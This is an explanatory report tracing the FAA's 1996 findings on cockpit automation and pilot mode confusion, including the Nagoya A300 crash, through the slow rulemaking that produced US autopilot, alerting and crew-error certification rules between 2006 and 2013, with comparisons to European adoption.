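# From the FAA's 1996 cockpit automation findings to certification rules in 2013: the delay, its causes and its bearing on AI oversight

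## What did the FAA find in 1996, and what did it ask for?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States and must approve an airliner's design before it can enter service there. In June 1996 an FAA team reported that pilots of highly automated airliners often lost track of what the automation was doing. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, the team's report, contains 51 recommendations, a few of which call for new rules on cockpit design. The FAA issued the rule that responded most directly to the report, on designs that lead crews into error, in May 2013, seventeen years later. It had issued a narrower rule on autopilots in 2006, and Europe had adopted the crew-error rule in 2007. Lawmakers now face a related problem with artificial intelligence, since some laws rely on a person to watch an automated system and step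 in when it goes wrong.

### Autopilots and modes

An automated airliner of the 1990s had three main automated flight systems. The autopilot moved the control surfaces, chiefly the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose, and the ailerons, which bank the wings. The autothrottle set engine thrust. The crew typed the route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a computer called the flight management system, which then sent targets to the autopilot and autothrottle.

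Each of these can operate in several modes, which determine what the automation controls and the target it works toward. During a descent in vertical speed mode, for example, the pilot picks a rate, such as 1,000 feet per minute. The autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold that rate while the autothrottle controls airspeed. In the mode that Boeing calls "flight level change" and Airbus, on the A320, calls "open descent", thrust stays at a fixed setting and the autopilot uses the nose to hold airspeed, so the rate of descent can vary. A pilot who believes the first mode is active when the second is will misread much of what the aircraft does next. Human factors specialists, who study how people perform with equipment and design for that performance, call this mode confusion. The FAA team listed five modes that crews could use for a descent.

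Pilots learn which mode is active from the mode annunciation, a set of abbreviations that appears on the main flight display in most of these aircraft. They select modes on a separate panel of knobs and buttons. On some aircraft types, a button lit up when pressed whether or not the mode had engaged, so a pilot who checked the button could wrongly believe the mode was active.

The automation can also change mode without any crew action at that moment. On some Boeing aircraft, if airspeed strays too far during a programmed descent, the system stops following the programmed path and holds speed instead. The annunciation changes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD" (VNAV stands for vertical navigation). This change is the only notice the crew gets that the aircraft has left that mode and will probably miss its next altitude restriction.

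### The Nagoya accident

The FAA ordered its study after a crash that killed 264 people at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994. David Learmount, a journalist at *Flight International*, reconstructed the flight from the recorder data, and the FAA team gave a shorter account that mostly agrees with his.

A China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching the runway in good weather with the first officer flying by hand. The crew accidentally pressed the go-around switches on the throttle levers, activating a mode that adds thrust and commands a climb so the aircraft can abandon the landing. Nothing the pilots did afterwards suggests that they knew the mode was active, although the display showed it. They cut the extra thrust, but the aircraft had already drifted above the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway. The first officer pushed the control column forward to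 get back down. Then the crew engaged the autopilot, apparently to help regain the glide slope. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilot began commanding a climb.

This was deadly because the pilot and the autopilot were moving different parts of the tail. The control column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot was adjusting the horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface to which the elevator is attached. The pilot held the elevator nose-down to land, which kept the aircraft from climbing as the autopilot's mode required, so the autopilot kept turning the stabilizer further nose-up. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, which hid how far out of balance the aircraft had become.

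In every other mode, a hard push on the column would have disconnected the autopilot. Learmount traced the exception to the aircraft's original European certification. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators then worked together, saw automatic go-around as an emergency measure for automatic landings in almost no visibility. They did not want a pilot to interrupt the maneuver by leaning on the column, so they required a deliberate disconnection. They dropped this requirement in March 1996 because of the accident.

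When the crew did disconnect the autopilot, the elevator could not overcome the stabilizer, and nobody reset the stabilizer by hand. An automatic anti-stall function then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The crew tried to go around but retracted the flaps too far. The nose reached 52 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled and hit the ground tail-first just short of the runway.

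Similar events had happened before. In February 1991 the pilot of an Interflug Airbus A310 at Moscow pushed against an autopilot that was flying a go-around. The autopilot trimmed nose-up against him in the same way, and the aircraft went through several extreme swings in pitch before the crew recovered it. In January 1989 the crew of a Kar Air A300 accidentally set off go-around mode on an approach to Helsinki. The FAA team listed both events in an appendix, and they support its argument that most accidents have precursors, which regulators should look for among incidents, common errors and difficulties in training. The team was answering people in the industry who had told it many times that a design feature must be safe because it had not yet caused an accident.

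### How the team worked

The FAA's Transport Airplane Directorate, the office responsible for airliner certification standards, chartered the team in March 1995. Two FAA engineers, Steve Slotte and Don Stimson, co-chaired it with Kathy Abbott, a human factors specialist at NASA. The other members were mostly FAA and JAA test pilots, operations specialists and human factors specialists. Three academics, Robert Helmreich, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, advised the team. It had no members from manufacturers or airlines, though it met with both.

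The study covered most of the automated airliners then in service with major carriers:

- the Boeing 737, 747-400, 757, 767 and 777
- the Airbus A300-600, A310, A320, A330 and A340
- the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, MD-90 and MD-11
- two versions of the Fokker F28, the -0100 and the -0070

The FAA team read accident and incident reports, research papers, trade journals, and accounts that pilots had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US program that collects reports of safety problems from the people involved. It also interviewed airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and researchers. Time was short, and the team neither ran nor paid for any new research, so it had no statistical sample of its own to show how often crews lost track of a mode or whether this happened more on some aircraft than on others.

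The appendix of examples contains 24 accidents and serious incidents. Learmount counted 13 involving Airbus aircraft, six involving Boeing and three involving McDonnell Douglas. The team chose these events as illustrations and did not adjust for how many aircraft of each make were flying, or how much they flew, so the counts do not show that Airbus cockpits were more dangerous. The team concluded that the weaknesses existed to varying degrees across all the aircraft types, whoever had built or operated them.

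The team acknowledged that the newer, more automated aircraft generally had a better safety record than the generation before. But it worried that if the accident rate stayed flat, the number of crashes would keep rising as air traffic grew. The worldwide accident rate for commercial jets had stayed at about two to three per million departures for twenty years, while departures rose from about 8 million a year to over 15 million.

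### What the team found

The central finding concerned mode awareness, the crew's knowledge of which automation mode is active, what it will do and which mode will follow. The team reported "a universal message of concern about each of the aircraft in our charter". Pilots repeatedly described asking what the automation was doing, why it had done something and what it would do next. Some of these pilots had thousands of hours on the aircraft type, which the team took as a sign that training alone would not solve the problem.

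"Universal" here means that the complaint came up about every aircraft. That is good evidence that the cause was something general about how the industry designed and used automation, rather than one bad product. It is much weaker evidence of how often the problem occurred, since pilots write to a reporting system when something has gone wrong and interviewees knew what the study was about. The team also relied on some research by its own advisers. It cited Sarter and Woods for the claim that crews tend to discover unexpected automation behavior from the movement of the aircraft more than from the displays meant to show it.

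The team gave fairly specific reasons why crews lost track of modes. Mode annunciations were small and competed for attention with large moving graphics on the same screen, so a pilot who was looking elsewhere when the mode changed could easily miss it. Manufacturers used different names for similar modes, and aircraft from the same manufacturer sometimes flew the same maneuver in different ways. There were also too many modes. No airline that commented used or needed all of them, but at least one customer wanted each mode, so manufacturers kept supplying them all.

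The team received a suggestion to stop displaying certain brief transitional modes, such as the one in which the aircraft levels off at a chosen altitude. It disagreed, arguing that crews need to know about any state that could change how the aircraft behaves or responds to them. In June 1994, an Airbus A330 had crashed on a test flight at Toulouse after switching unexpectedly into such a mode, which lacked the protection against excessive pitch that might have saved the aircraft.

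Behind these problems the FAA team named five deficiencies in the aviation system:

1. **Communication and coordination.** Designers, airlines, regulators and researchers did not pass on what they knew. Major US airlines had planned to begin exchanging safety data in January 1996, and the exchange did not take place, mainly because of legal worries.
2. **Processes.** Manufacturers typically brought in human factors specialists late or in limited roles, and regulators often judged the cockpit as a whole only during flight tests, when changes were expensive.
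3. **Criteria, methods and tools.** It was easy to get people to agree that automation should suit its users and much harder to get agreement on how to achieve or test that.
4. **Knowledge and skills.** Some airlines gave pilots very little training on the vertical navigation modes, which the industry regarded as the hardest to understand. Abbott told Learmount that most pilots reported learning the automation on the job, and that they needed about a year of airline flying to become competent.
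5. **Cultural differences.** In one survey by Helmreich and colleagues, the share of pilots who thought their airline expected them always to use the automation ranged from 32% to 84% between national cultures. A designer who assumes one typical pilot will be wrong about many real ones.

The team insisted that these problems were connected and warned that fixing one alone might reduce safety. This is plausible, because a new procedure that makes up for a bad display can hide the display's fault from whoever later changes the procedure. But it fit poorly with regulators' practice of amending one numbered rule at a time.

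### Certification and the gap in Part 25

Type certification is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design under its airworthiness rules. For US airliners, those rules are Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA amends them over time, so each design has a certification basis, which lists the rules it must meet and the amended version of each. These are normally the versions in force when the manufacturer applies. A new rule therefore applies only to later designs, unless the FAA separately orders a change to aircraft already in service. The FAA team also found that applicants often won approval for a feature by arguing that the agency had accepted it before.

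In 1996 the FAA already had sensible advice on announcing automatic mode changes to pilots, but it was in an advisory circular on electronic displays. Unlike a rule, an advisory circular is not binding. It describes one acceptable way of meeting a rule, and a manufacturer may propose another. The autopilot rule, Section 25.1329, required some means of indicating the current mode to the crew when navigation equipment was steering the autopilot, and did not accept the position of a selector switch as that means. It did not address whether a busy pilot would notice the indication. The circular warned that a change of wording alone was inadequate to announce an automatic mode change, and suggested a box around the new text or about ten seconds of flashing.

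The larger gap was in certification testing. Part 25 had a method for assessing workload, because the FAA had to decide how many pilots an aircraft needed, and an appendix listed the factors to evaluate. It had no comparable method for assessing whether a design made mistakes likely. The team considered error analysis as fundamental as workload analysis, and wanted certifiers to look for features that would predictably lead to mistakes before an aircraft entered service.

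The team's survey of the rules found several provisions in Part 25 that dealt with error. Manufacturers had to place controls to prevent confusion and accidental operation, and section 25.1309 called for systems and warnings that minimized crew errors which could create additional hazards. Many other sections ruled out any maneuver that needed exceptional skill, strength or alertness. But these provisions mostly covered aircraft handling, particular controls, or what happens after equipment fails. At Nagoya the autopilot worked as designed, and the danger came from how the crew and the autopilot interacted.

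The FAA relied largely on the judgment of its test pilots rather than on a method. The team thought this judgment was generally good, but test pilots are far more experienced than many of the pilots who will fly the aircraft. Manufacturers also complained that results varied with who made the decision. When a design change looked too expensive, the usual remedy was to write a procedure for the crew.

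### The 51 recommendations

The team sorted its recommendations into eight groups.

| Group | Number | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of and incentives for safety | 3 | Track precursors as well as accidents; investigate why people made errors |
| Management of automation | 5 | Give pilots clear guidance on using the autopilot; review existing autopilots for hazardous behavior |
| Situation awareness | 9 | Train crews on modes; standardize controls and mode names; improve feedback |
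| Communication and coordination | 10 | Share safety data; fit air traffic procedures to automated aircraft |
| Processes | 3 | Write design principles; review human performance during certification |
| Criteria and regulatory standards | 4 | Evaluate designs for error; update the rules on autopilots and warnings |
| Knowledge and skills | 13 | Revise pilot training; put human factors specialists in certification offices |
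| Culture and language | 4 | Study cultural effects; simplify messages for non-native English speakers |

Most of the recommendations concern training, research, air traffic control or the FAA's own staff. Four are for changes to the design rules or to how the FAA applied them.

The team's most far-reaching recommendation, Criteria-1, was that the FAA require, as part of type certification, an evaluation of each cockpit's susceptibility to design-related crew error and the consequences of such errors. The team did not expect to eliminate error, since that would mean removing the human flexibility that also prevents accidents. It admitted that existing methods of analysis might be inadequate and that acceptable ones could take a long time to develop, and it asked the FAA to start as soon as possible.

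Under Processes-2, the FAA would write rules requiring a review of human performance that began early in a design and continued through every stage. The review would cover whether crews could understand the modes, what feedback they got, and how the cockpit systems fitted together. It would also apply to later modifications, which companies other than the original manufacturer often design.

In Criteria-3, the team wanted a harmonization working group to rewrite the autopilot rule, section 25.1329, with human factors specialists taking part. Such a group is a committee of US and European regulators and industry that drafts common text for both sides. The subjects the team listed included mode complexity, the number of modes and how the aircraft announces them. Criteria-4 named three more rules to update. Two were design rules, one on warning lights and one on the flight director, a display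 that shows the pilot which way to steer. The third was an operating rule on the failures that airlines must report, and the team wanted it to include significant failures of automation.

The team's 51 recommendations differ in force. In six, the team asked the FAA to require something of someone else. Four of these apply to airlines, through their training, manuals or briefings, and only Criteria-1 and Processes-2 apply to the companies that design cockpits. In eight others the main verb is "encourage". These include the requests for better feedback to crews, for standard mode names and selector panels, and for manufacturers to treat human factors as a core discipline. The team had heard about problems with mode awareness everywhere, and it asked the FAA to compel airlines to train pilots better but only to encourage manufacturers to build clearer displays. Any binding demand on the displays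 would have to come through the four recommendations on design rules.

The FAA team did not prioritize the 51 recommendations, partly because it feared that the FAA would carry out only those at the top of the list. It expected resistance over money, legal liability and other issues, and it recommended a follow-on group to plan and track the work. Learmount reported that NASA and the FAA were to lead such a group, chaired by Abbott and Slotte, and that the improvements would take "the next five or more years".

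## How did the findings become rules, and where did the years go?

The FAA Human Factors Team could recommend changes to Part 25, but it could not make them. Each change had to go through the FAA's rulemaking procedure, which includes an advisory committee, an economic evaluation and a period of public comment. Three of the rules that came out of this procedure affect how crews understand and use their automation:

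- Section 25.1329 covers flight guidance systems, meaning the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director. The FAA issued a new version in April 2006.
- Section 25.1322 covers warnings and other alerts to the crew. The FAA issued a new version in November 2010.
- Section 25.1302 covers the equipment that crews use, and its purpose is to reduce design-related crew error. It was an entirely new rule, which the FAA issued in May 2013.

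They correspond roughly to the team's recommendations on design rules: Criteria-3 for autopilots, Criteria-4 for alerts, and Criteria-1 and Processes-2 for crew error.

### The rulemaking procedure

The procedure came out of an attempt to save time. In 1988 the FAA and the JAA began to harmonize their airworthiness rules, because manufacturers who sold aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic had to meet two sets of requirements that often had the same aim. The agencies soon found that their usual methods were making too little progress. The FAA had set up the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee in 1991 to produce better rules "in less overall time and using fewer FAA resources", according to its proposal for the autopilot rule, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004). In 1992 it gave the committee all the harmonization work. By 2004 the committee had 74 member organizations.

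A harmonized design rule went through these steps:

1. The FAA publishes a task in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, and the committee accepts it.
2. The committee passes the task to a harmonization working group, which drafts the rule, the guidance to go with it and an economic analysis. The group's meetings are not generally open to the public.
3. The part of the committee that deals with airliners and engines, called the issues group, votes on the working group's report. If the members accept it, the committee sends it to the FAA as a recommendation. The FAA does not have to use the committee's wording.
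4. The FAA writes its own version and an economic evaluation. An executive order requires it to show that the benefits justify the costs, and several statutes require it to consider small businesses, foreign trade and large costs to states or companies.
5. If the proposal counts as "significant", the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews it.
6. The FAA publishes the proposed rule and invites comments. It allowed about sixty days for each of these three rules.
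7. The FAA answers the comments, makes any changes and publishes the final rule.
8. The rule takes effect, which in these cases happened one or two months later.

Executive review had little visible effect in the three cases. The FAA classed the autopilot and crew-error rules as not significant. The budget office classed the alerting proposal as significant, but for the unusual reason that it would bring US standards into line with those of other countries.

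The new requirements also take time to reach cockpits after the effective date, because they apply only to later designs and to some changes to older ones. A change is significant if it undermines the assumptions behind the original approval. The FAA gave two examples in its autopilot proposal. A company that replaces an old analog autopilot with a digital one may normally use an earlier version of the rule, because the change is not significant. Giving an aircraft its first automatic landing system is a significant change, so the company must meet the latest version unless it can show that this would be impractical.

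### The autopilot rule

The FAA published the autopilot task on August 28, 1997, fourteen months after the team's report. The notice, *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issues* (1997), assigned a new working group to update the rules on autopilots and flight directors. The group also had to review recommendations on crew error and cockpit automation from the FAA Human Factors Team, a similar JAA group, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. So the 1996 findings entered the rulemaking procedure fairly quickly and by name.

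The FAA gave the working group eighteen months, so its recommendation was due by the end of February 1999. The committee sent one on April 26, 2002, more than three years late. When the working group held its fifteenth full meeting in January 2002, three issues could still have led the manufacturers to file a dissent.

The group settled one of them by changing the draft guidance. The other two concerned how much the rule would demand of manufacturers, who did not want to repeat flight tests in icing conditions where an autopilot already had a good service record, or to add new sensors to protect against flying too slowly. The FAA and JAA offered to explain the limits of the rule in its preamble, the commentary that the FAA prints with a rule. But the standard form for a working group's report had no place for preamble text, so three trade associations wrote the text themselves and sent it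 in a letter on April 4. The committee forwarded the letter with the rest of the package.

The FAA then took almost 28 months to publish a proposal, although it had put the rule in a "fast track" program that it started in November 1999. It acknowledged the recommendation together with a batch of others, the oldest of which dated from December 1999.

Some of the FAA's work in this period was substantive redrafting. One part of the rule limits how much an aircraft may jolt when the autopilot disconnects. The committee wanted to define "minor" and "significant" jolts in the non-binding advisory circular. The FAA thought the concepts were too hard to grasp without a definition in the rule itself, so it moved the definitions there. It also tightened the limits for normal conditions, because the committee's draft had not clearly separated them from the limits for unusual conditions. The committee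 discussed and accepted these changes.

The proposal appeared on August 13, 2004, and the comment period ended on October 12. Ten organizations and individuals responded. The FAA made no substantive changes, but it did not publish the final rule until April 11, 2006, eighteen months after the comment period closed. The rule took effect on May 11.

In the final rule, also called *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the FAA estimated that the benefits would cover the costs if the changes prevented seven accidents in 34 years. It admitted it could not be certain the changes would have prevented earlier accidents. It went ahead partly because business jets were getting more sophisticated autopilots and large airliners had already had serious accidents involving theirs.

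### The alerting rule

The alerting rule started last of the three. Section 25.1322 had not been amended since it took effect in February 1977. It set the colors of warning lights but did not cover sounds, text messages or the priority of simultaneous alerts. The FAA Human Factors Team asked for an update in 1996, but the FAA did not assign the task until April 2002.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of the FAA and the industry, had also recommended in May 2001 that the FAA revise the rule to cover "smart" alerting systems, which hold back alerts that the crew does not need at that moment. The FAA's proposal, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2009), drew on this recommendation. It also traced the rulemaking to a crash at Detroit in August 1987, in which 154 people died after the takeoff warning system failed to tell the crew that the aircraft was not set up correctly. June 1996 is therefore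 a somewhat arbitrary starting point for this rule, whose new version came 23 years after the Detroit crash.

The working group had a report ready by February 2004, less than two years after it received the task. The issues group put off its vote because the draft guidance had too little on the use of color on displays. It then called a special meeting for May 14 rather than wait for its regular one in June. According to the minutes in *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee Meeting on Transport Airplane and Engine Issues* (2004), the representative of the small-aircraft manufacturers wanted no delay in sending the documents to the FAA, because the safety team had set a deadline. The members accepted the report unanimously, and the working group considered the rule suitable for the fast track.

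The FAA published its proposal on July 9, 2009, more than five years later.

The FAA's short economic evaluation used estimates from three manufacturers, which put the extra design and certification cost at an average of $0.7 million for each new aircraft design. The FAA expected 0.55 new designs a year, so the rule would cost $385,000 a year, or $7.7 million over twenty years. It valued a serious injury at $830,000, so if the rule prevented ten in that time, the benefit would be $8.3 million and the rule would pay for itself. The FAA considered this extremely likely, given how often confusion over alerts had contributed to accidents.

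Comments were due by September 8, 2009, and the FAA reopened the period the following week, in *Flightcrew Alerting; Reopening of Comment Period* (2009). All eighteen commenters broadly supported the proposal, but their comments changed it in one respect. The FAA had wanted to forbid amber and yellow for advisory alerts, the least urgent kind, so that pilots would not confuse them with cautions. Boeing and Airbus replied that they knew of no accident or incident caused by this confusion, and that pilots could tell apart only a limited number of colors on a display. The FAA agreed and dropped the ban, as it explained in the final rule, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which it published on November 2, 2010. The rule took effect on January 3, 2011.

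### The crew-error rule

Section 25.1302 was the closest response to the team's most far-reaching recommendation, and it took the longest. The FAA's committee file, *Flight Crew Error* (1999), shows that on July 22, 1999, the agency assigned a Human Factors Harmonization Working Group to review the existing rules and recommend how to address the ways cockpit design and certification contribute to crew error.

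The working group's final report is dated June 15, 2004, the first day of the regular issues group meeting that the alerting group had been unwilling to wait for. The FAA therefore received both reports within about a month of each other. It published the alerting proposal in July 2009 and the crew-error proposal on February 3, 2011. The same branch of the FAA's airliner certification office handled all three rules, and the notices for alerting and crew error list the same technical contact.

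The comment period closed on April 4, 2011. Only six organizations responded: Airbus, Boeing, Cessna, Garmin, Mitsubishi and the Air Line Pilots Association. None of them opposed the rule. Boeing welcomed it, and Airbus commented only on the guidance. Cessna and Garmin worried about the cost of showing compliance. The FAA rejected most of the requests for changes and, on its own initiative, clarified one sentence. It published the final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), on May 3, 2013, 25 months after the comment period had ended. The rule took effect on July 2. (The FAA first numbered it Amendment 25-138 and changed this to 25-137 a year later, in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew; Correction* (2014).)

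An advisory circular of the same name, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), came out on the same day as the rule. The FAA had published a draft with the proposed rule, so manufacturers could comment on the rule and the means of meeting it at the same time.

The full count runs from the team's report on June 18, 1996:

- From the report to the task, on July 22, 1999, took 3 years and 1 month.
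- From the task to the working group's recommendation, on June 15, 2004, took 4 years and 11 months.
- From the recommendation to the proposed rule, on February 3, 2011, took 6 years and 8 months.
- From the proposed rule to the final rule, on May 3, 2013, took 2 years and 3 months.

The total is 16 years and 10½ months. The longest stage, from the recommendation to the proposal, took 39% of that time. The FAA started this stage with a complete draft from a group that included its own specialists, and had to turn it into a proposal. Economic evaluation cannot have taken much of the time, because the FAA did not do a full one. It concluded that manufacturers already met the equivalent European rule or intended to, and that the US rule would therefore cost them nothing extra.

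### The three rules compared

The table shows how many months each rule spent at each stage, followed by the date the stage ended. For the alerting rule, the recommendation date is the day the issues group accepted the report.

| Stage | Autopilot (25.1329) | Alerting (25.1322) | Crew error (25.1302) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 report to task | 14 (Aug 1997) | 70 (Apr 2002) | 37 (Jul 1999) |
| Task to recommendation | 56 (Apr 2002) | 25 (May 2004) | 59 (Jun 2004) |
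| Recommendation to proposal | 28 (Aug 2004) | 62 (Jul 2009) | 80 (Feb 2011) |
| Proposal to final rule | 20 (Apr 2006) | 16 (Nov 2010) | 27 (May 2013) |
| **1996 report to final rule** | **118** | **172** | **202** |
| Final rule to effective date | 1 (May 2006) | 2 (Jan 2011) | 2 (Jul 2013) |

Each figure is rounded separately, so some columns add up to one month more than the total.

The delays came at different stages for each rule. The autopilot rule spent almost half its time with the working group. The alerting rule spent only two years there, and most of its delay came before the FAA assigned the task and after it received the recommendation. The crew-error rule was slow at every stage. The working group and committee had it for 59 months, and for the other 144 it was with the FAA or under review elsewhere in the government. Blaming only the committees or only the FAA would explain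 some of these delays but not others.

Public comment took very little of the time. Each comment period lasted about two months, no commenter opposed the crew-error rule, and the other rules drew general support. The FAA's work after the comments were in took longer. The agency needed 18 months to finish the autopilot rule and 25 months to finish the crew-error rule, though both differed only slightly from the proposals.

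The time from recommendation to proposal also grew with each rule, from 28 months to 62 and then 80. Three rules are too few to establish a trend, and the FAA received two of the recommendations at nearly the same time. But the FAA's experience with the autopilot rule did not make the later ones faster.

### Was it seventeen years?

US regulators took seventeen years after the 1996 report to adopt a rule on design-related crew error. Summaries of this history often give that figure for the regulators' entire response to the report, but it is wrong for rules on the design of automation modes as a whole.

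The autopilot rule came nine years and ten months after the 1996 report, and mode confusion was one of its main subjects. In the proposal, the FAA described the report at length and named "mode confusion resulting in crew errors" among the problems it wanted to solve. It wrote the final rule specifically to address pilots' confusion about several aspects of the automation, including mode changes the system makes by itself.

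Ten years is still a long time, and the rule was narrower than the team's findings. Its definition of a flight guidance system leaves out the flight management system, on which the troublesome vertical navigation modes depend. The United States had no rule meeting the team's wider request, for a check of the whole cockpit, until 2013. The FAA therefore took ten years to issue a rule on autopilot modes and seventeen to issue a general rule on designs that lead crews into error.

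### Europe's earlier adoption

Europe had the crew-error rule well before 2013. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which began work in September 2003 and gradually took over from the JAA, adopted its own section 25.1302 from the same working group's text. This is usually dated to 2007, but the FAA gave the year as 2006 in its final rule, citing Amendment 3 of EASA's certification rules for large aircraft. EASA therefore took two or three years after the working group's report to adopt the rule, while the FAA took almost nine.

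The gap between European and US adoption was about six years, or closer to seven if the FAA's date is correct. Both sides ended up with requirements that the FAA regarded as identical. But one purpose of harmonization was to spare manufacturers from having to deal with different rules in Europe and the United States, and they still had to deal with them during those six or seven years.

The gap also affects how much the US delay mattered. The FAA expected every company seeking its approval for a new airliner design to seek EASA's approval too. If so, American manufacturers had to meet the crew-error rule in their new designs years before it became US law, and the effective delay for those designs was closer to eleven years than seventeen. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, doubted that the European rule had this much influence. It told the FAA that very few applicants had truly complied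 with the rule, and that there had been few completely new designs since 2006. Most projects were changes to existing aircraft, which often did not have to meet the latest rules.

Europe was six years ahead on the crew-error rule but behind on autopilots and alerting. EASA published its proposal on autopilots, *Flight Guidance Systems*, in 2006, the same year the FAA's final rule took effect. On alerting, EASA was still beginning its rulemaking when the FAA published a proposal in 2009.

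### What the FAA used in the meantime

Manufacturers kept designing cockpits while the committees met, and the FAA used the old rules and several kinds of temporary measures to decide whether to approve them.

The FAA's advisory circular on autopilots dated from July 8, 1968, and stayed in force until July 17, 2006, when the FAA replaced it with *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2006). Two years earlier, the FAA had acknowledged that autopilot technology had outpaced the circular and that it was using interim policy and issue papers to fill the gaps. The FAA had no circular of its own on alerts. The working group reported in 2004 that the only guidance on how to meet the alerting rule was European.

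The FAA uses an issue paper, which covers one certification project, to set out a question that the rules do not clearly answer, such as how a manufacturer will show that a new kind of display is acceptable. The paper records its own and the manufacturer's positions until they agree. This lets the FAA raise a problem with a design years before it can change a rule. The FAA does not normally publish issue papers because they contain details of unfinished designs, so it is hard to know how often it used them to deal with confusing modes.

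When a design has a novel feature that Part 25 does not cover, the FAA can go further and issue special conditions, which are binding but apply only to that design. One set appears in the *Federal Register* of April 11, 2006, just before the autopilot rule. It covers an aircraft with an automatic function that adds thrust when the wing is close to stalling, similar to the one that pushed the nose up at Nagoya. Among other things, the FAA required that this function not normally switch on during ordinary maneuvers.

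The FAA also issued policy memoranda on human factors in certification plans, the documents in which manufacturers explain how they will show that a design meets each rule. The memoranda described what FAA staff should look for in these plans, so staff could raise questions about crew performance early in a project. This was part of what the team had wanted in Processes-2 and did not require a new rule, but it gave staff no new power to refuse a design.

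These measures were probably most useful where Part 25 already had a rule on the subject. An FAA specialist could use an issue paper to argue that the old requirement to indicate the autopilot's current mode called for a clearer display. It was harder to object that a cockpit as a whole encouraged mistakes, because no rule dealt with this directly before 2013.

Working project by project also took up staff time. The FAA complained that because the alerting rule was outdated, it had to write issue papers and special conditions whenever a manufacturer wanted to install an advanced cockpit, and that this made more work for the manufacturer too. Results could also vary between FAA offices, as manufacturers had complained in 1996. When Cessna warned that the new crew-error rule was so subjective that officials would disagree about it, the FAA replied that "it is the lack of any criteria that leads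 to differences".

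## Why did it take so long?

The working group finished its draft of the crew-error rule on June 15, 2004. The eight years before that are fairly easy to explain, because the subject was hard and the joint committees were slow. It is more puzzling that the FAA then took nearly nine years to issue the rule, since EASA turned the same draft into a European rule in two or three. The FAA gave no reason for the gap when it published its final rule. Judging from how it handled this rule and others, the agency most likely gave the rule low priority, and Europe's earlier adoption probably lowered that priority further.

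There are five main explanations, and each implies that the delay should appear in a particular place.

| Explanation | Where the delay should appear |
|---|---|
| The science was not ready | Before June 2004, while experts were still working out what to require |
| Harmonization with Europe added steps | In the joint drafting, with both sides adopting the rule at about the same time |
| The FAA was slow at all rulemaking | In every rule, to a similar degree |
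| Cost-benefit tests work against rules aimed at rare accidents | At the point where the FAA had to justify the cost |
| People resisted the change | In the working groups and public comments, where industry had a voice |

### The science

The FAA team had warned in 1996 that this part of the work would be slow. It found that neither designers nor regulators had adequate methods for evaluating how a cockpit contributes to crew error. It wanted a working group to decide which existing methods were acceptable, what new ones the FAA needed and what research would help develop them.

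One of the team's examples was the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The team thought the crew might have set the wrong rate of descent because the control panel displayed descent angles and descent rates in similar ways. Someone had raised this similarity during the aircraft's certification. The people involved decided that the mode annunciations and the main flight display would clear up any confusion, and that crews would follow procedures for monitoring their descent. They had needed no new science to notice the problem, but they had no accepted method for finding out whether it was dangerous enough to justify a redesign.

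The team also deliberately chose a slower route. In 1996 another working group was already revising section 25.1309, the rule on equipment and system safety, and was considering a requirement to account for errors by crews and maintenance staff. The team asked that group to leave the wording on crew error alone and hand the subject to a new group, because error analysis was much broader than that section. The team wanted the FAA to change its rules together rather than one at a time. This was sensible, but the new group did not get its task until July 1999, and the older group might have produced a narrower requirement sooner.

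The new group then took 59 months, but that is weak evidence that the science was difficult. The autopilot group took 56 months on a subject that already had a rule, and it spent some of that time arguing about icing tests and the cost of sensors.

The state of the science explains very little of the delay after June 2004. EASA thought the draft was good enough to adopt, and the FAA did not wait for mature methods either. In the final rule, the FAA said it expected to refine the methods of compliance as it and the industry gained experience. It could have taken the same approach several years earlier.

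### Harmonization with Europe

Joint drafting must have added some time, since regulators and companies from two continents had to agree on each requirement. It is hard to say how much, because nobody drafted the same rule alone. The closest case of a regulator acting by itself is the JAA's decision to drop the requirement that had kept the autopilot engaged at Nagoya. Learmount reported that the decision came directly from the accident findings, and it came less than two years after the crash. But the JAA only had to delete one requirement, which is much easier than writing a new one for the whole cockpit.

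EASA adopted the crew-error text about six years before the FAA, even though the change from the JAA to EASA should have slowed Europe down. EASA had been operating for only nine months when the working group finished, while the FAA had gone through no such reorganization.

The FAA finished its autopilot rule before EASA did, so harmonization did not force the two agencies to move together either. In September 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint FAA and industry group, published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, an update of the 1996 report. It lists international harmonization as something US safety standards must achieve. Harmonization limits what the FAA can write, but for crew error it also gave the FAA a finished text to match.

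### FAA rulemaking in general

Complaints about the FAA's speed are much older than the 1996 report. In 1978, two congressmen asked the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA managed aviation safety. GAO concluded that the FAA should do more to respond quickly and effectively to safety problems.

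GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) covered 76 "significant" rules that the FAA worked on between fiscal years 1995 and 2000. The agency finished 29 of them, in a median time of about two and a half years from the formal start of the project to the final rule. The times ranged from less than a year to almost fifteen years, and six of the 29 rules took ten years or more.

These figures leave out the time before the FAA formally started a project. GAO looked at 20 rules that Congress had ordered and 12 that the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended. The FAA took at least five years to start work on a quarter of the rules from Congress and a third of those from the Board.

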